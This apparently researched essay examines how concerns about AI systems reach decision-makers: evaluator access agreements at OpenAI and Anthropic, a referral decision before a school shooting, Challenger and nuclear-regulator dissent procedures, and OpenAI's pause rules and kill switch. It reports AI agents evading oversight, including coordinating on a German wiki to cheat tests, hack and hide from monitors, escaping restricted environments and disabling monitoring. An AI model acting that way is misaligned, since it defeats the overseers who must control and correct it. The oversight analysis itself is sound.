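The investigators admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, was more critical. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), he argued that groups such as METR have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

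This dependence doesn't make the findings unreliable. The report embarrassed OpenAI, and an evaluator who wanted only to please the company would hardly have published it. The dependence matters more for escalation, because an evaluator who is unsure whether a warning sign is serious may decide that reporting it isn't worth annoying the host, much as a nurse may decide not to disturb a busy doctor.

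### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

During that investigation, METR and Redwood Research were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and gave them computers that stayed in the building.

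The evaluators found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, to escape their restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

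The public got only a broad summary, on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal the redacted information on their own. In this respect, the terms were stricter than those of the Hugging Face investigation.

In November, OpenAI announced a larger programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI links it to the voluntary accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.

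Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models might secretly work against their developers. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI agreed not to hide anything merely because it was unfavourable. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can explain how the gap affects its conclusions.

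The rules on talking to staff are more worrying for anyone who wants employees' warnings to reach outsiders. Apollo's researchers can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. An employee who has failed to persuade a manager therefore can't quietly ask an evaluator for a second opinion. The researchers also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

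Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless it confirms the finding independently or OpenAI attests to it, although Mowshowitz notes that Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses. This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an offhand remark can be wrong. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

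Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

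METR can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so it can review how staff behave as well as how the models behave. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

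These terms were hard to obtain. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR is also the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is at the lowest level and needs permission to publish.

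| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | What the company can redact | What evaluators can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI set the dates, both sides agreed the questions | Any non-public information, except the general terms | Whether important information is missing |
| Three-week test of OpenAI's monitors | Not clear | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
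| Apollo at OpenAI | Both sides agree it | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Largely METR, outside the excluded categories | Narrowly defined categories | Whether they were justified |

It is unclear in all four cases whether an evaluator can require a senior person to review a concern. The accounts of these agreements mostly cover what evaluators may see and publish, which is evidently what the two sides argued about. But an evaluator watching a live system may need a review more urgently than they need to publish.

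A METR researcher at Anthropic might notice one morning that agents in a current training run are getting around a boundary. She tells the engineers responsible, who think the behaviour is harmless. She could write a report, but the run might be over before anyone read it, so it would be better for someone senior to look at the evidence that afternoon. A friendly company would probably arrange this if she asked, but a right to that review would matter when the company was busy, embarrassed or close to a launch.

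Anthropic compares the arrangement to placing resident inspectors in large banks. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat better than it is. Bank inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, so the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

### The wiki incident

Some outside observers have no agreement with anyone. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki as a message board. DseWiki was a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming that anyone could edit. Nolan reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing advice on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

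The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. One agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page. Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, later reconstructed the episode. They found that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to the company. They inferred that OpenAI's employees had found out and shut the agents down.

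OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this did not fully address the accusation about executives. It did not say when it had learned of the incident. It said the incident was similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for deciding which incidents to make public.

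OpenAI's defence has some merit, since no American law required it to disclose the incident. But two members of Congress had written to the company after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

Of the people involved, the moderators most resemble a patient's relatives. They saw the problem as it happened and deleted pages, but they could not stop the agents and had no obvious way to reach someone who could. If they had been able to call OpenAI's security team in June, the team might have learned about the agents' cooperation before the tests that led to the break-in. The call might also have achieved nothing, if the people who took it already knew about the cooperation and thought it unimportant.

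Nightingale's report and the press coverage made OpenAI respond publicly, but they came after the agents had stopped. Publicity can correct a company's account of past events and may make the company more careful, but it is a poor way to deal with a danger that is still unfolding.

### What an AI counterpart would need

An AI company could start with the evaluators it already admits, because it knows who they are and they have seen the evidence. Their agreements could include a clause such as this invented one:

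"An evaluator who believes that a system is causing serious harm, or may soon do so, can require a review by a senior person who does not manage that system. The review must begin within one hour. Within 24 hours, the reviewer must tell the evaluator what they decided and why. The company may not reduce or end the evaluator's access because of the request."

The last sentence addresses Krueger's worry about good graces, at least on paper. A company could still decline to renew an agreement and give another reason. That would be harder if an evaluator's agreement ran for a fixed period and the board had to approve ending it early.

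Like the outreach team, the reviewers should not be responsible for the schedule of the run they are reviewing, and they must be able to understand the evidence without relying on the people responsible for that schedule. A member of the legal department would meet the first condition but probably not the second. Few people meet both conditions, so a company might have engineers from one research team review another team's runs.

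People outside the company need a separate way to call for a review. The owner of a website that agents are attacking can send records of the activity, which makes the report easier to check than a general complaint. But the owner may not know whose agents they are. The accounts on DseWiki used OpenAI's name, but other agents may not name their developer. A shared line could pass the report to every developer that might be responsible and record who replied. A body outside the companies would run it, just as Queensland's telephone line is outside the ward.

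Companies could also adapt the daily question by having a senior reviewer ask evaluators each week whether anything has become more worrying, rather than waiting for them to make a formal request. Evaluators can answer a question more easily than they can lodge a complaint against the company hosting them. The same question would work for the contractors and customers who use a new model before its release.

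Finally, companies should publish how many requests they receive, how many turn out to involve a real danger and how long the reviews take. NHS England publishes the number of calls made under Martha's Rule and what they turned out to be about, but not how long the reviews took. Without the published figures, nobody could check whether the critics' predictions about the rule had come true.

### Cost, confidentiality and frivolous calls

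So far, only 1,014 calls under Martha's Rule, or 8% of the total, have been about something non-clinical. Another 3,340 did not concern acute deterioration but did raise a clinical problem, such as a delayed scan or a mistake with medication. Merope Mills told the BBC that critics had predicted patients would ring to complain about the food or ask for a cup of tea. In NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months*, she says that the process "is not being overused". She is hardly a neutral judge, but the call figures support her claim.

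The workload has also been small. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported a total of 1,180 calls, little more than one a week each. The health service has about 1.5 million admissions a month, although some wards had not yet started. Calls were still rising, partly because more hospitals had joined, and they would presumably rise further if more than a third of the public knew about the rule.

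The experience should carry over fairly well to evaluators. If a company had 30 evaluators who each asked for one review a month, and each review took a senior person two hours, the reviews would take 60 hours a month. That is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and most evaluators would surely ask less often.

The hospital model carries over badly to the general public. A patient's relative is at the hospital and can see the patient, while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users who see only their own conversations. If 100 million people used a product each week and one in 100,000 asked for a review, the company would receive 1,000 requests a week. A five-minute first look at each would take 83 hours. If one in twenty then needed an hour's review, the total would be 133 hours, or the work of three or four people. A large company can afford this, but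 it would have to rely on first-line reviewers who close 95% of the requests they see, with the risks that involves.

Some callers would also be malicious. A competitor might invent an emergency to disrupt a launch, or somebody might send thousands of reports written by a chatbot. An outsider's call should therefore lead to a review but not automatically stop anything. The company could give priority to callers who supply records it can check against its own.

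Confidentiality is a more serious objection to publishing findings than to reviewing them. AI companies fear that evaluators will give their designs to rivals, and The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's head of safety research wanted to be sure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property. But an evaluator who asks for a senior review is telling the company about its own system, so a company that won't let an evaluator publish a finding has no comparable reason to refuse to discuss it.

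Replying is harder, because a full explanation may contain secrets. A company could tell a website owner that it had found the agents responsible and stopped them, without describing the model. It could tell an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement much more. If the company believed it couldn't share its reasons even with the evaluator, a board member could read them and confirm that someone had answered the concern.

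## Handling a concern that senior staff reject

A warning can reach the right people in time and still fail because they decide not to act on it. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose conversations described gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but OpenAI only banned the account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself.

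### What OpenAI confirms, and what others report or allege

OpenAI confirms the outline of these events. O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and people then reviewed it. These reviewers had to judge whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met this threshold.

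The known details of the internal debate come from The Wall Street Journal, but articles that retell its report differ on who decided against contacting the police. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and the company's leaders overruled some who recommended contacting the police. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote that a dozen employees debated the question and ultimately decided against a referral. Only in the first account did senior staff reject a recommendation. O'Leary's letter is compatible with either account.

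By November 2026, relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district had brought 41 lawsuits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

Plaintiffs in thirty complaints filed in September also allege that public-relations executives overruled the investigators. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes one complaint that blames Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone who works under him. The plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a person believes but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role.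 He called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision.

This allegation deserves little weight until a court has seen the internal records. British Columbia considers those records and the chat logs the most important evidence, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026). OpenAI wants the full account history to stay sealed and argues that releasing it could harm the police investigation. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about its policies and its dealings with Van Rootselaar. On 17 December, a judge is due to hear a newspaper publisher's request to open the court records.

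The wording of the threshold may have mattered as much as the people who applied it, whoever they were. The attack came eight months after the flag, so a reviewer in June could have been certain that the danger was real and still have doubted that it was imminent. If a rule requires both, a credible danger goes unreported when its timing is unknown.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental health contacts, so a report from OpenAI might have alarmed them or changed nothing. The ban didn't remove the danger either. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

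### How the threshold changed

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if the company discovered it today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

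OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible", so the change is in the evidence that reviewers need. When software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Users who lose their accounts can appeal, but OpenAI describes no equivalent appeal for a reviewer whose recommendation to call the police is rejected.

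OpenAI may have missed an opportunity when it changed its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote in late February 2026 that the company had begun refining them with experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by then, reviewing the cases OpenAI had declined to refer under the old ones might have led it to refer this account to the police while Van Rootselaar was still alive. According to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked for a similar review of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year.

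OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests. The number therefore can't show whether the new criteria increased referrals or prevented any violence. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including referrals by country.

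### The case for letting senior staff decide

Senior staff often have good reasons to reject a concern. They may know how many similar conversations came to nothing, what privacy law allows and how the police in a particular country are likely to respond. Rejecting a concern after review is also normal in hospitals, where reviewers changed nothing after 42% of the Martha's Rule calls about patients who were actually deteriorating.

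A low threshold for calling the police also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone. With a high threshold, reviewers refer 10 of the 20 to the police, along with 1% of the harmless users. With a low threshold, they refer 16 of the 20, along with 10% of the harmless users. The low threshold means they refer six more dangerous people, but also about 900 more harmless ones, or 150 for each extra dangerous person. These figures are invented, but violence is rare enough that any real threshold involves a trade-off of this kind.

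A company that reviews a false alarm internally loses some staff time, but if it reports the false alarm to the police, most of the harm falls on someone else. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on his conversations, which allegedly included plans to kill his son. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or deprived an innocent man of nearly two months of freedom. Experts urged caution when Canadian ministers threatened to make reporting compulsory, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

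These are strong reasons to set a high threshold for calling the police, but not for getting a second opinion. A company can let any reviewer demand a second opinion and still report few cases. That opinion could come from outside the company. In early 2026, Solomon and Altman discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. More people would read private conversations, but far fewer harmless users would have to deal with the police.

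This decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, as does the on-call decision before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

### *Challenger*, and why the reviewer should not own the schedule

Senior staff know more of the context, but they may also have more to lose from a delay. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown.

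The NASA managers who heard this advice were responsible for having the boosters ready. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The head of engineering changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch over its engineers' objections. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

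The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The people who had rejected the engineers' concern also decided whether to pass it on, and the commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about it.

The managers argued that the link with temperature looked weak, because gases had damaged the seals on a warm day as well as on a cold one. But they were considering only the flights with damage. The commission later looked at every flight and found damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, and on all four launches at 63°F or below. Anyone at the meeting could in principle have made this comparison, since the flights had already taken place, but a reviewer with a free day and no stake in the launch would have been much more likely to make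 it.

The schedule can distort even an honest manager's decision. In the earlier example about OpenAI's on-call staff, a needless stop lost one day and a serious incident lost thirty, so stopping was worthwhile if the chance of an incident was above about 3%. Suppose a manager feels the whole loss from a delay but only a fifth of the loss from an incident, because other people would suffer the rest. To that manager, an incident seems like a loss of six days, so stopping seems worthwhile only if the chance is above about 17%. The manager would let the test continue at a 10% risk and sincerely believe this was sensible.

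A reviewer can also be too cautious. If the company blames them for every incident but they never have to explain a delay, they might stop work over trivial risks. The reviewer therefore needs to understand the consequences of a delay without being personally responsible for the deadline.

OpenAI says its investigators and legal department both report to its chief strategy officer. That executive also defends their decisions in public, which will make it harder for OpenAI to prove that its reviewers were independent. This doesn't show that business strategy affected the Tumbler Ridge decision.

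### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Some organisations give employees a way to appeal when a manager says no. Formal dissent is a recorded disagreement with a decision that someone at a higher level must answer. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a differing professional opinion. NRC (2023) sets out the procedure in a directive:

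1. The employee discusses the disagreement with managers, unless circumstances prevent it.
2. The employee describes the agency's position, the alternative and the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course. The employee can also suggest experts to review the case.
3. A programme manager screens the submission and may try to settle the matter informally.
4. A panel of experts who had no part in the original issue examines it and writes a report.
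5. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, makes a decision and explains it to the employee.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

The NRC aims to finish the first five steps within 135 business days and an appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. It can act sooner if the public may be in immediate danger. The panel is independent, but it only advises. The manager who decides may run the office whose position the employee is challenging, which makes the appeal more important.

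Few people use the procedure. Employees filed 28 differing opinions in the ten years from 2004, and the agency had decided 24 of them by late 2014, according to NRC (2014). In a staff survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. The NRC found this encouraging, but it had almost 4,000 employees. If the survey was representative, about 600 would have been unwilling to use it, roughly twenty times the number of cases filed in a decade.

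The number of decisions also doesn't show how often the dissenters were right. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended that the agency track which cases had made a positive difference. It also warned against judging the procedure by the number of cases, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

Harrison collected more than 400 complaints and found that employees who had filed dissents mostly doubted that the procedure worked, while the managers who decided those dissents mostly thought it took too many hours. He proposed keeping the procedure open to everyone but spending less time on minor or repeated issues, for example by using a smaller panel or none. This is sensible as long as the manager whose decision is disputed doesn't decide what counts as minor.

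### Retaliation against dissenters

Reports of retaliation persist, but the evidence is thin. In 2000, the NRC's inspector general found a strong belief among staff that filing a dissent would harm their careers, according to *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*. Some cases had also remained open for years. In 2014, Senator Edward Markey said that NRC whistleblowers had told his staff about systematic retaliation. The agency's spokesman replied that not every formal objection ended badly and pointed to a division chief who had filed one, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*.

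The results of a later internal study look more damning, but the sample may have been tiny. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that in a 2016 survey every respondent who had used the procedure felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* inferred from the percentages that about nine people had answered a similar survey in 2013. In 2016, every question had a result of either 0% or 100%, which is what a single respondent would produce.

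Nobody could calculate a rate of retaliation from these surveys. They also record employees' perceptions, and a dissenter might have missed a promotion for other reasons. Even so, staff won't use a procedure to raise warnings if they believe it will damage their careers, whether or not that belief is correct. An AI company with only a few dissents a year would also have too small a sample for percentages to be useful, so it would learn more by interviewing each dissenter a year later.

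### Formal dissent at NASA

Under NASA's management rules for space flight programmes, someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. After a dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends. Managers at the next level then decide. If the dissenter is still not satisfied, the case can continue upward as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency.

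NASA also separates responsibility for running a programme from responsibility for judging whether it is technically sound. A project manager manages the budget and schedule, while engineering and safety specialists have their own chain of command. If the manager and the specialists disagree, they should resolve it before the project goes ahead. The manager may sometimes proceed while the disagreement continues, but has to tell the next level of both chains. If this rule had applied to *Challenger*, the officials who approved the launch should have heard about the engineers' objection.

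| | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent | OpenAI police referral, as described in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the case | Independent panel of experts | Managers at the next level | Trained staff, with experts for difficult cases |
| Who decides | Head of an office or region, or a deputy | The same managers | Not stated |
| Final appeal for staff | Agency's top manager or the commissioners | Administrator | None described |
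| Time allowed | 135 business days, then 77 for an appeal | No set number of days | None stated |

It is hard to tell how well NASA's procedure works, because at the time Harrison compared the NRC with other organisations, NASA measured it only through questions in staff surveys.

The crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 shows that a formal route for taking concerns to the top doesn't guarantee good decisions. Thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station, and a mission planned for eight days lasted months. NASA eventually made the cautious choice to send the capsule back empty and bring the two astronauts home in a different spacecraft, as Aerospace America recounts.

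In February 2026, NASA released the findings of an independent investigation. The investigators blamed "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" as well as faulty hardware, according to Smithsonian Magazine. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership.

These findings are about leadership and culture in general, so they are only indirect evidence about dissent. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) addresses dissent more directly. Roberto co-wrote a study of the *Columbia* disaster, in which engineers failed to get the images they wanted, and he thinks many of the same obstacles to expressing dissent contributed to Starliner's problems. If he is right, NASA's culture discouraged people from using its procedure for dissent.

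### What a refusal should record

A senior reviewer can reject a concern and turn out to be wrong without having behaved badly. To defend the decision later, the reviewer needs a record made at the time. The cases above suggest what it should contain:

- **The concern and the evidence.** The person who raised it should approve the wording, so that nobody weakens the warning while summarising it. As at NASA, the record should separate facts that both sides accept from facts in dispute.
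- **The rule and the part of it that was not met.** "Below the threshold" is too vague. At OpenAI, it matters a great deal whether the reviewers thought the threat wasn't credible or only that it wasn't imminent.
- **The best argument against the decision, and the answer to it.** Harrison notes that at the US Food and Drug Administration, a manager who goes against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why.
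- **The name of the person who decided, and any stake they have in the outcome.** This includes responsibility for a deadline, a budget or the company's image.
- **What the company will do instead.** Someone should be responsible for each step, such as looking for new accounts after a ban.
- **When to look again.** The record should give a date and list the events that would reopen the case earlier, including a change in the criteria.
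- **Whether the person who raised the concern still disagrees, and how they can appeal.**

Here is an invented example:

"I have decided not to tell the police about a user who described attacking his workplace, although two reviewers recommended it. The threat is credible because he says he owns a gun, but he has not mentioned a date. The best argument against my decision is that he has raised the subject on nine days this month. I think he is describing anger rather than a plan, and a psychologist who read the messages agrees. We have banned the account, and Priya will check every week for new accounts. I will review the case on 1 July, or immediately if he returns or our criteria change. I have no responsibility for this product's sales or publicity. Both reviewers still disagree and can appeal to Daniel by noon tomorrow."

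This would take perhaps fifteen minutes to write, and a reviewer who can't answer the best opposing argument may change the decision while writing. The record should stay confidential because it describes a person who may be harmless.

Lawyers may object that plaintiffs would use such records in court, as British Columbia hopes to use OpenAI's. That is a real risk, and a company that expects lawsuits may prefer to write down as little as possible. But good records also protect a company that has acted properly. If OpenAI's records from June 2025 show who decided and why, they could settle the allegation about Lehane far more convincingly than Kwon's denial can.

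An AI company would need a much faster appeal process than the NRC's. If a model is already in use or a test is running, someone outside the project should hear the appeal within hours. A dispute about a launch or a restart can usually wait longer, and one about a long-term policy could take weeks.

Appeals also have to end. The NRC won't reopen an issue it has already decided unless there is significant new information, and it expects dissenters to carry out their assigned work even if they still disagree. These rules are fair when an independent person has examined the concern and explained the decision, but they are much harder to justify when the only reviewer was the manager whose launch the concern would have delayed.

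## Giving overseers the power to stop or override a system

Even a fast appeal takes hours, and AI agents can do serious damage in that time. An overseer with the power to stop a system can halt it first and argue afterwards. But people who have this power often don't use it. OpenAI has tried to solve this by expecting its on-call staff to pause an activity whenever they cannot rule out danger.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

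Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the rule on 18 August 2026, about five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It works in three steps:

1. Software monitors the model. Business Today describes several layers: probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other AI models read its reasoning and check how it uses tools, and investigative agents can go through the whole record to judge whether a person should step in.
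2. If the monitors find something concerning, they notify security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
3. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. They can end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the monitors noticed it, even if everyone met both targets. That would still have been much faster than the response on 19 July, when responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests. If OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, the new rule would have required a pause well before the agents read the stored secrets.

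The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI estimates its newer monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, early enough for them to intervene. Staff might still not have responded to the page, and the 30-minute rule is meant to ensure that they do.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Under the rule, anyone who wants to continue a test after a severe alert has to show that the alert is false, whereas previously anyone who wanted to stop a test had in effect to show that it was dangerous. Taken literally, the new standard is demanding, because an alert that correctly reports agents exchanging forbidden messages is not false even if the messages look harmless.

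The rule on whether to pause or continue a run matters only when staff are still unsure after half an hour. Suppose they receive 100 severe alerts in a year, ten of which concern real dangers, and can resolve 60% of each kind within that time. That leaves four dangerous runs and 36 harmless ones unresolved. A rule to continue when unsure would let the four dangerous runs go on, while a rule to pause would stop all 40.

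If each pause lasts three hours, the company loses 108 hours of harmless work, or 27 hours for each dangerous run it stops. That seems worthwhile for a company whose agents have already broken into another firm. But if only one severe alert in 100 were real, the loss would rise to 297 hours per dangerous run, and managers would soon want to weaken the rule. Reversing the burden of proof is therefore practical only if a reasonable share of the company's severe alerts are real.

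The rule also leaves staff some room to avoid a pause. OpenAI "expects" them to pause, and they judge for themselves whether they have shown that an alert is false. A tired engineer might close an alert on thin evidence. Requiring a second person to agree before anyone closes a severe alert would add little work, since there should be few such alerts.

Incidents in October 2026, described in Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), showed that the rule depends on monitors sending alerts and rating them severe.

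### The late stop in September, and what OpenAI changed

When a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, a person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone shut it down by hand.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it did not, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, the pause came almost two hours late. An unreliable automatic stop may even make people slower to act, because they can assume that if a run is still going, somebody has judged it safe.

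OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. It also found earlier cases that its monitors had rated less severely than expected. In some, an agent's failure to find the information it wanted was treated as evidence that it had failed to get out, although it had contacted outside services.

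In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every job has an identification number. Before a model produces any output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A stop order withdraws that permission, and the output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

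This design doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction to shut down. The job may keep running, but it can't get anything more from the model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops all model output if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI has therefore accepted some needless stops across its research to avoid losing control during a fault.

But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor orders the stop. Control Room would have made little difference in September if staff had spent the same two hours wondering whether to use it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system to stop a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

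OpenAI went further on 18 November. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, training now stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site. For this danger alone, staff no longer have half an hour to decide whether to stop. That is sensible, because training takes place without internet access and a needless stop only causes a delay.

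### What the EU's AI Act requires

OpenAI chose its own rule and can change it. The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to give overseers the power to intervene. It divides this responsibility between the provider, which develops a high-risk AI system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mainly about how the provider designs the system. An overseer must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The overseer must also be able to do two things:

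- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The words "in a safe state" matter because stopping can itself be dangerous. A training run can just stop producing output, but a machine moving something heavy may have to put it down before it stops.

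Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Generally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If there is doubt, the action does not go ahead, as with OpenAI's rule. Police and border authorities are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law.

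Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants. A recruiter who thinks the software has underrated one applicant can put that person back on the list. If she notices that it consistently ranks women lower, the company may have to stop using it altogether. But the duty to suspend use falls on the company, and the Act does not require that the recruiter herself be able to do it. Article 26 also doesn't specify who may decide to resume use. "Authority" could mean the power to switch off the software or only to reject individual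 rankings, so the company should write down which it means.

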